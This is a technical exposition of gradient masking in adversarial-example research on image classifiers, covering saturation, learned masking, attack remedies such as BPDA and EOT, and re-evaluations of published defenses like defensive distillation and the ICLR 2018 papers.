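$$p_j=\frac{e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad L=\ln(1+e^{-g}),$$

and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x L=-p_j\,\nabla_x g.$$

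The gradient of the loss therefore points in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest, but its size is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. In exact arithmetic, this scaling would not affect FGSM, because multiplying the gradient by a positive number leaves the signs of its entries unchanged.

With a gap of 120, $p_j$ is about $7.7\times10^{-53}$. This is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as zero. The true class gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss, its gradient and the FGSM step are all zero.

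An adversarial example may still be close to the original input. If the gap changes at an average rate of 2 per unit change in each of 3,072 pixel values, and the network is linear over the allowed set, a budget of 8/255 can reduce the gap by about 193, from 120 to $-73$. The classifier is then about as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one.

The problem begins at gaps well below 120. At a gap of about 17, the sum $1+e^{-g}$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed loss is zero. The gradient isn't zero, because software usually computes it from the probabilities, and $p_j$ stays above zero until the gap reaches about 104. But the true class's probability has rounded to 1, so its contribution to the gradient is lost. Between gaps of about 17 and 104, an attack therefore works only to raise the wrong class's logit, even if lowering the true class's logit would do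 more damage.

Talluri reports a related problem, which Guo and colleagues call imbalanced gradients. One term in the loss has a much larger gradient than another, so the attack follows almost only the larger one and ends at a poor solution. The gradient is neither zero nor random, and the problem can arise even if nobody built anything into the model to cause it.

Defensive distillation, a 2016 defense, systematically produces saturation. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then omits the division at test time. With a temperature of 100, a gap of 1.2 between the divided logits becomes a gap of 120 at test time. Papernot and colleagues tested temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 on MNIST. FGSM examples computed on the distilled network failed to fool it, but those computed on an undistilled substitute, which still had its gradients, succeeded at every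 temperature.

### Zero gradients in undefended ballot readers

Saturation also occurs in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is marked or blank, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. Their hypothetical attacker controls the printing of ballots and wants bubbles that look empty to count as votes. Almost every model was at least 99.9% accurate on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles.

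Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, all of which the models classified correctly, and recorded each step at which every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear cases, the gradient was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones. For a linear model, the gradient was never zero. They believe they are the first to report gradient masking in classifiers without a defense.

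An easy task probably makes gradient masking more likely. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant larger than 1 lowers the cross-entropy further, so training tends to keep widening the gaps between logits. When Mahmood and colleagues added ambiguous marks to the training data, the number of zero gradients for the ResNet-20 fell from 1,000 to 179. The small network's count hardly changed, with 498 zero gradients on the marked bubbles.

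Mahmood and colleagues trace the zeros to underflow, using one image with logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$ as an example. The wrong class's probability is about $3.4\times10^{-43}$, which they treat as zero. A 32-bit number can be this small, though with reduced precision, so the probability becomes zero only if the hardware or software discards such tiny values. Some systems do, and the value is close to the limit, so their explanation is probably still right. They also suspect a shortened number format that their graphics hardware uses by default, but that format keeps the same range of exponents, so it should affect precision more than underflow.

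The effect on measured robustness was large. The table gives the percent accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks under APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. APGD was run first with cross-entropy as its loss and then with the difference between the two logits, which doesn't saturate.

| Loss that APGD maximized | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
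| Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Difference of logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy figures rise with the budget, which true robust accuracy can't do. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a competent attack could not leave accuracy at 64.4%.

A zero gradient doesn't prove that a nearby adversarial example exists. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear cases kept 100% accuracy at 8/255, whether the attack used cross-entropy or the logit difference. It may be robust at that budget, or both attacks may have missed adversarial examples. At 255/255, the logit-difference attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the cross-entropy attack left it at 100%.

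The same network can have useful gradients for one loss but not for another. Masking is therefore strictly a property of a model and an attack together, though researchers usually describe it as a property of the model alone.

### Masking that a network learns

Gradient masking was a by-product of ordinary training in the ballot readers. Adversarial training can cause it more directly, because the training loss is low whenever the attack used in training fails, whatever the reason.

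The risk is greatest with one-step attacks, which are popular because they are cheap. Training on ten-step PGD images takes eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. Training on FGSM images takes two. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can reach a low loss on FGSM images in two very different ways. It can classify every image in the allowed set correctly, as intended, or it can bend its gradients so that FGSM produces harmless images. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the unwanted outcome, called a degenerate minimum, as

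$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y).$$

The one-input classifier is a small example of this. If the network is trained only on $u=-1$, the value FGSM produces, the training loss does not penalize the error at $u=1$.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that FGSM images made on an adversarially trained network are easy to classify even for undefended models, so the training had made the attack itself weaker. The finding counts against the simpler explanation that the network merely memorized what FGSM perturbations look like, because the perturbations would then still harm other networks, which haven't seen them. It is also a reason to doubt the 0.91% that Papernot and colleagues measured by running FGSM against an FGSM-trained network.

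To remedy masking, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposes training on a multi-step attack or taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training can't influence. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the single-step attack but adds penalties to the loss, and claims robustness against multi-step attacks too. If that claim holds, single-step training makes masking likely but not inevitable.

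Learned masking can appear abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks gains robustness for some time, then quickly loses nearly all of its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows this happening in the ninth epoch (pass through the training data) when training used FGSM from random starting points with a budget of 16/255. A random start is evidently not enough to prevent the collapse at this budget. Larger budgets should make it more likely, because a single step then lands further from the point where the attack computed the gradient, and the network has more room to curve in between.

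Lin links the collapse to what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, which are training images that the attack perturbed to mislead the classifier but that fail to do so. He describes a feedback loop in which a slight distortion of the boundary between classes produces a few abnormal examples, training on them distorts the boundary further, and the next round of attacks produces more. He found that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse, which is better evidence that they cause it than a correlation in time would be. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because a penalty that suppresses them may also smooth the network in other ways.

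In later work, Lin attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", features of the weights that let the network resist the training attack without learning real robustness. Perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, which describes the images that go wrong rather than the weights responsible.

### Masking under a multi-step attack

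Multi-step training makes masking harder to learn, because the network's gradients would have to be misleading at every point along the attack's path instead of at one. Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of obfuscated gradients in the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but training with several steps doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. It minimizes

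$$L(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the robust term. A multi-step attack approximates the maximum. It can't start at the unmodified image, where the divergence is at its minimum and has a gradient of zero, so it begins with a small random displacement.

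Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES runs, by chance, end with much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. This happened more often with smaller training batches, lower values of $\beta$, higher learning rates and more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10. They identified gradient masking as the cause by measuring the gradients and how well the attacks converged. An earlier paper, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, had listed TRADES among the computationally demanding but dependable alternatives to one-step methods.

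The role of $\beta$ is consistent with the general pattern, since a lower value puts less weight on keeping predictions stable around each image. Talluri overstates the finding by presenting it as a direct contradiction of the view that TRADES is safe. A failure that depends on the settings is compatible with sound results under other settings, and Talluri's own table lists the settings as the root cause.

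The finding matters most for model selection. Many researchers train several networks, or save one network at several epochs, and keep whichever has the highest PGD accuracy on a validation set. If masking raises PGD accuracy in a few of them, this procedure will tend to pick those. Li and colleagues suggest changing the settings, retraining, or adding Gaussian noise to the inputs when a convergence measure passes a threshold. They also saw some affected runs return to normal as training went on, so the result of a check at one epoch may not hold for the same network at another.

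## How can an attack succeed when gradients are masked?

An attacker who knows why a gradient is useless can usually replace it with a better one or do without it. The replacement doesn't have to be exact, because the attacker tests every candidate image on the real, defended classifier. The table lists the usual remedies for each cause of masking.

| Cause of masking | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
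| A component such as rounding has no useful gradient | BPDA: differentiate a smooth substitute | More attack steps |
| Random numbers at test time make the gradient noisy | EOT: average over many draws | One gradient computation per draw |
| A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode | BPDA, or reparameterization | Finding a suitable substitute or a new set of variables |
| The softmax saturates | A loss computed from the logits | Almost none |
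| The gradient leads to a harmless local maximum | Random starts, transfer or search by queries | Repeated runs or many queries |

### Differentiating a substitute

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for components whose gradients are missing or useless. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the network on the image and stores each layer's output, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the component's derivative with that of a differentiable function that has similar outputs. The attacker then uses the resulting gradient in PGD.

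The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It suits a preprocessor $q$ that barely alters the image, such as a denoiser or JPEG compression. Since $q(x)\approx x$, the attacker treats the derivative of $q$ as that of the identity:

$$\nabla_x L(q(x),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_v L(v,y)\Big|_{v=q(x)}.$$

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the unprocessed image. For the linear classifier that rounds its inputs to the nearest tenth, this gives a score gradient of $(3,-2,1)$ instead of zeros. Moving each input by 0.3 against the sign of its gradient changes $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ to $(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, the adversarial example that FGSM and PGD missed.

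The substitute is used only on the backward pass because using it on the forward pass too would make the attack follow the slopes of a different classifier. Take the earlier one-input classifier, whose score rises with $u$ below 0.5 and falls steeply above it, and add a preprocessor that rounds $u$ to the nearest multiple of 0.3. The attack starts at $u=0.46$. If the identity replaces the preprocessor on both passes, the slope is computed at 0.46, where the score rises, so the attack moves down, away from the error. If the identity replaces it only on the backward pass, the slope is computed at the rounded value of 0.6, where the score falls, so the attack moves up. Once $u$ passes 0.75, the preprocessor rounds it to 0.9, where the score is $-0.15$, and the attack succeeds.

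Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the component on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The substitution takes one line of code. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, a 2025 paper on simulations of many interacting agents, *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), gives a formula that works equally well for attacks. To replace a function $h$ with a smooth $\tilde h$ on the backward pass only, the programmer calls

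$$h^{\dagger}(x)=h(x)+\big(\tilde h(x)-\overline{\tilde h(x)}\big),$$

where the bar tells the software to treat that term as a constant. The two terms in brackets cancel, so the value is exactly $h(x)$, but the derivative is that of $\tilde h$. The choice of $\tilde h$ involves a compromise. A close match reduces the error in the gradient, but a smooth function that follows every step of a rounding operation is almost flat between the steps, which brings the original problem back.

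BPDA also helps with components that are differentiable but very deep. Replacing such a component with the identity function in the backward pass skips the long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses BPDA to save time and memory. The defense cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small stages, and computing exact gradients through all of them takes a lot of both. The shortcut ignores the cleaning's effect on the gradient, so a failed attack of this kind is weak evidence of robustness.

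BPDA often needs more steps because its gradients contain errors. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes another image-cleaning defense, runs BPDA for 20 and 200 steps for this reason. More steps help if the errors point in different directions from step to step and partly cancel, but not if the substitute is wrong in the same way every time.

### Thermometer encoding in full

Thermometer encoding shows how an attacker can build a substitute when the identity won't do, because the component turns one number into several. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the code for a pixel value $v$ is

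$$\tau(v)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v>k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.62 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value by 0.031 leaves the code unchanged, but lowering it by 0.031, to 0.589, turns the sixth entry from 1 to 0. A small change to the pixel can therefore change one of the network's inputs by a full unit.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp:

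$$\hat\tau(v)_k=\min\big(\max(v-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

For 0.62, the entries are 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.02, followed by four zeros. Rounding each of them up gives the real code. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would always give zeros and is presumably a slip.)

The ramp has a slope of 1 at every level below the pixel value and 0 at every level above it. The backward pass therefore uses the sum of the loss gradients for the first six code entries as the pixel's gradient. No allowed change has exactly this effect, since lowering 0.62 by 0.031 alters only the sixth entry. But neighbouring entries represent neighbouring brightness levels and probably affect the loss in similar ways, so the sign of the sum can still be useful. On the forward pass, the ramp would feed the network fractions such as 0.52, although the network was trained only on zeros and ones. That may be why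 using the ramp on both passes worked so much worse.

The original tests of the defense used LS-PGA, a version of PGD for discrete codes that was developed with the defense. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial examples, LS-PGA reduced accuracy to 50% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network without the encoding.

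In a stronger version, the designers added adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA per training image, and they claimed 80% accuracy at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with LS-PGA and then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues explain the lower figure by saying that the network had trained against LS-PGA, a weak attack, and couldn't adapt to a stronger one. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the 30% refutes the claim of 80%, but the comparison doesn't strictly prove that the encoding made adversarial training worse.

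### Averaging over randomness

If a defense draws random numbers at test time, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on average over the draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average. With $L_r$ for the loss under random draw $r$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x,y)]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x,y).$$

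At each step, the attacker runs the defense $n$ times with fresh random numbers, computes a gradient each time, and moves along the average.

Suppose one entry of the gradient follows a normal distribution over the draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single draw is right about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws leaves the mean at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of the average is right about 84% of the time. If all entries behave this way, an $\ell_\infty$ step achieves about 8% of the largest possible effect on the average loss with one draw and about 68% with 100. Getting 95% of the signs right would take about 270 draws.

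The number of gradient computations grows in proportion to the number of draws, so an attack with 100 steps and 100 draws per step requires 10,000 per image. Fewer draws may be enough. Athalye and colleagues found that ten gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning.

An attack with many steps already does some averaging, because each step uses a new draw. In the example, 100 small steps with one draw each would move the entry in the right direction overall about 79% of the time, if the mean gradient stays the same and the entry never reaches the edge of the budget. That is nearly as good as the 84% from a single averaged step with the same number of gradient computations, although the entry moves a shorter distance because the small steps partly cancel. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues, cited in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic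 Smoothing* (2026), found no advantage of EOT over ordinary PGD until the standard deviation of the noise reached 0.5.

Against a randomized defense, the attacker should average the gradients within every PGD step. Tramèr and colleagues criticize an evaluation that instead ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each run follows a poor gradient, averaging their results is unlikely to produce a good perturbation.

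EOT removes noise but not bias, a distinction Javeri and colleagues draw for defenses that mislead an attacker in a fixed direction. If a bad substitute shifts the mean in the example from 0.1 to $-0.1$, averaging 100 draws gives the wrong sign 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a single draw. Averaging also fails if every draw gives a gradient of zero, as with a defense that adds noise and then rounds. The attacker then needs BPDA inside each draw. One example is ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image with a procedure that isn't differentiable. Against one CIFAR-10 version, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 35% with BPDA alone and 15% with BPDA averaged over 40 draws.

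### Searching only where the defense does nothing

Some defenses replace an image with the most similar image from a learned set, such as the possible outputs of an image generator, and classify the replacement. The search for the replacement is a long optimization, and gradients through it tend to vanish or explode. Reparameterization avoids the search. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $h(z)$ all lie in the learned set, so that the defense returns them unchanged:

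$$q(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

The attacker adjusts $z$ rather than the pixels until $h(z)$ is within the budget of the original image and the classifier mislabels $h(z)$. The gradient has to pass through $h$ and the classifier only once.

As a small example, let the learned set be a circle of radius 1, and let the defense move every point to the nearest point on the circle. The original input is $(1,0)$, and the label changes at an angle of 20 degrees. The attacker sets $h(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and varies only $\theta$. At 20 degrees, the $\ell_2$ distance from the original input is about 0.347, so the attack succeeds with any larger budget.

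A failed reparameterization attack doesn't show that the defense is robust, because the attack doesn't search images outside the learned set. In the example, the closest point that the defense moves to 20 degrees lies slightly inside the circle, at a distance of about 0.342. That point is within a budget of 0.345, but reparameterization would miss it.

The method can also fail when a defense only approximates the projection it describes. Defense-GAN projects each image onto the set of handwritten digits that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples within this set, which would defeat a perfect projection because it would leave them unchanged. But Defense-GAN searches for the projection by gradient descent, which doesn't always return the same image and often removed the perturbations. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45%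 of images.

### Choosing a better loss

Saturation needs no change to the defense's gradients, only a loss without the softmax. The logit-margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

$$M(x,y)=\max_{j\ne y}z_j(x)-z_y(x).$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong (ignoring ties). The attack on the ballot readers recovered a usable direction because this loss's gradient lacks the probability factor that makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

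The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a million changes no label but makes the loss and its gradient a million times larger. Ordinary scaling does no harm to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but an extreme factor could push the numbers outside the computer's range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence:

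$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{j\ne y}z_j-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 120 and the others have 0 and $-40$, the margin loss is $-120$ and the DLR loss is $-0.75$. Dividing all three logits by 100 changes the margin loss to $-1.2$ but leaves the DLR loss at $-0.75$.

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest logit. With two classes, using the second-highest instead would make the loss equal $-1$ for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues therefore used only the numerator, which is the margin loss, on their two-class ballots.

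Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a published CIFAR-10 defense. With the original logits, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions. They also used APGD to compare three losses on 43 models with deterministic defenses against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Although the last two averages are close, on individual models the margin loss was up to 21% worse for the attacker than DLR and never more than 5% better. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

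A loss can have useful gradients and still be the wrong one for an attack to maximize. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack. They found an inconsistent loss in the evaluation of a defense that gives each class its own detector and predicts the class with the highest detector score. The original attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 2 and the best wrong class scores 1. Raising both scores by 5 increases the loss from 1 to 6 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Lowering the true class's score to $-1$ and the wrong class's score to 0 reduces the loss to 0 but makes the classifier wrong. The wrong class's score minus the true class's score ranks these outcomes correctly.

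Tramèr and colleagues used such a difference and attacked each wrong class in turn. This reduced the defense's accuracy from 55% to 37% when the defense was set to reject 5% of legitimate inputs.

DLR isn't fully consistent by this standard either. In the example with logits of 120, 0 and $-40$, lowering the third logit to $-120$ raises the loss from $-0.75$ to $-0.5$ without bringing the classifier any closer to a mistake. However, DLR is positive only when the label is wrong, so an optimizer that found its maximum would always find an adversarial example if one existed. An attack can also succeed with an inconsistent loss. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used one against three networks that vote on the label, and accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

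Neither logit loss can fix a gradient that rounding or randomness has corrupted before it reaches the pixels. In those cases, the attacker has to combine the loss with BPDA or EOT.

### Attacks that don't use the defense's gradient

When a classifier's gradients are unusable, or lead to local maxima of the loss that don't cause a misclassification, an attacker can use another model's gradients or only the classifier's outputs.

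Researchers call an attack through a substitute network, such as the one by Papernot and colleagues, a transfer attack. It takes little computation, especially if a suitable substitute already exists, and the target's masking can't interfere with that computation. But the two networks have to be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues warn that using the same architecture isn't enough to ensure this, because networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks typically can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

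Transfer attacks can show that a robust accuracy estimate is too high, but the estimates they give can also be too high. Against thermometer encoding, perturbations from an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under LS-PGA, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAFER, a defense that randomly alters its input images. SAFER gave large gains against transfer attacks but only a small one against EOT with eight draws per step.

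Transfer attacks work best when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical network that is easier to attack, for instance by removing a layer that only disturbs the gradient.

The simplest score-based attack estimates each slope from a finite difference in the probabilities or logits that the defended classifier returns. The two points it compares must be far enough apart for the score to jump between them. For the classifier that rounds to tenths, moving the first entry from 0.5 to 0.51 doesn't change the score, but the scores at 0.6 and 0.4 are 1.8 and 1.2. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by the distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 3, which is the weight that rounding had hidden.

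Estimating one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image with two queries for each of its 3,072 pixel values would take 6,144 queries. Random search can need far fewer. Croce and Hein allow Square Attack, a random search method, 5,000 queries for its entire run on an image. Other defenses require far more queries. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the loss jump after tiny changes to the image. They averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

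A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. It typically starts from an image that the classifier assigns to another class and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. It succeeds if it gets within the perturbation budget. On the one-input classifier, PGD from $u=0$ moves away from the error, but a decision-based attack can start at $u=1$, where the label is wrong. Querying the midpoint between a correctly labelled input and a misclassified one halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. With thousands of dimensions, the attack must also search along the boundary for the point closest to the original, which takes many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues say that decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run until they stop improving.

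Both kinds of query attack do poorly against randomized defenses, because two outputs may differ by chance alone. If each label in the ten-query search has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. The attacker can repeat every query and take an average or a majority vote, but this multiplies the already large number of queries.

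## What happened when published defenses were attacked again?

Much of the evidence that published robust accuracies are too high comes from researchers who attacked other people's defenses again. Four rounds of this work between 2016 and 2020 covered 33 methods, and the original claims held for only two.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation inflates a network's logits until the gradients vanish. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that distillation cut the success rate of attacks to below 0.5% on MNIST and below 5% on CIFAR-10. The attack in these tests switches a few pixels fully on or off, using gradients to choose the pixels that move the image towards a target class.

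Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired that attack, mainly by dividing the logits by the training temperature before the softmax. Distillation at a temperature of 100 had raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482, and the division reversed this increase. The repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, although Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

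Days later, two of the defense's designers, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), published further tests in its favour in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at temperature 100. Papernot and McDaniel didn't test the repaired attack, so their results didn't refute the earlier break.

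A longer paper, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that became standard tools for testing defenses. The $\ell_2$ version searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a target class $t$ by solving

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The second term stops falling once the target's logit leads all the others by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ makes the network misclassify with more confidence. The attack repeats the search with different values of $c$ to balance the two terms. Because it uses logits, the saturated softmax doesn't affect it, and it fooled distilled networks on every image tested. On MNIST, the distillation temperature was almost uncorrelated ($-0.05$) with the size of the perturbation needed.

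On CIFAR-10, distillation doubled the average $\ell_2$ distance to the easiest wrong class, from 0.17 to 0.36. Carlini and Wagner concluded that it added almost no value, which is a little harsh given that increase, but 0.36 is still below the common budget of 0.5. They couldn't explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after the division that had fixed the other attack.

The designers of defensive distillation revised it in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the revision as an attempt to get around the gradient masking.

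### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. An attacker must then both cause a wrong label and get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against three attackers. One didn't know about the detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender trained it but had no access to the trained detector or its exact training data.

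No detector withstood the attacker with full knowledge. Five gave no increase in robustness, three gave a slight increase, and two gave a useful one only on simple images. Many of the original results had depended on weak attacks. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by FGSM and the pixel-switching attack. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger $\ell_2$ attack. Even when the attacker was unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images.

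Another detector's statistic responded to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly brighter in adversarial versions. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the statistic didn't separate natural from adversarial images there.

The detector that did best runs the network about 30 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and rejects images on which the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a loss that combined the classifier and the detector, as they had done with other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then averaged a logit loss over several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the defense look fairly robust.

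The successful attack needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times as large as without the detector. Carlini and Wagner call this the only detector they didn't completely break. Their attacks were targeted, and they judged the perturbations by whether a person could see them. At a fixed budget of 0.5, the detector might have kept a good deal of its accuracy against this attack. Carlini and Wagner also often had to rebuild the detectors themselves, because they could not get code for seven of the ten, even on request. A poor reconstruction could make a detector look weaker than the original, and they found the one that reads inner layers very hard to train.

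### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues took the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, and kept every one that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two papers with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box robustness, which left nine. One of the nine proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed, as a way to recognize adversarial examples, though its authors said they didn't intend it as a defense.

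Athalye and colleagues kept their attacks within the white-box threat model that each paper had set, including its norm and budget. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 randomly chosen images, each with a random target class.

The table gives the accuracy that remained, with each defense on its own rather than combined with adversarial training.

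| Defense | Problem with its gradients | Data | Budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 |
| LID | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5 |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$, normalized) | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0 |
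| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$, normalized) | 55 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15 |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. They count a defense as fully circumvented even if it keeps a few percent accuracy under attack, as PixelDefend does.

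**Stochastic activation pruning** randomly switches off some of a network's internal values, which its designers claimed made the network more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. They had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. Using many steps and gradients averaged over random draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

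**Random resizing and padding** kept 32.8% accuracy, on images that the network had originally classified correctly, against the strongest attack in the original paper. That attack optimized each perturbation against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the perturbations overfitted to that set. The designers dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible", but EOT, which samples new sizes and positions at every step, reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attack again counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

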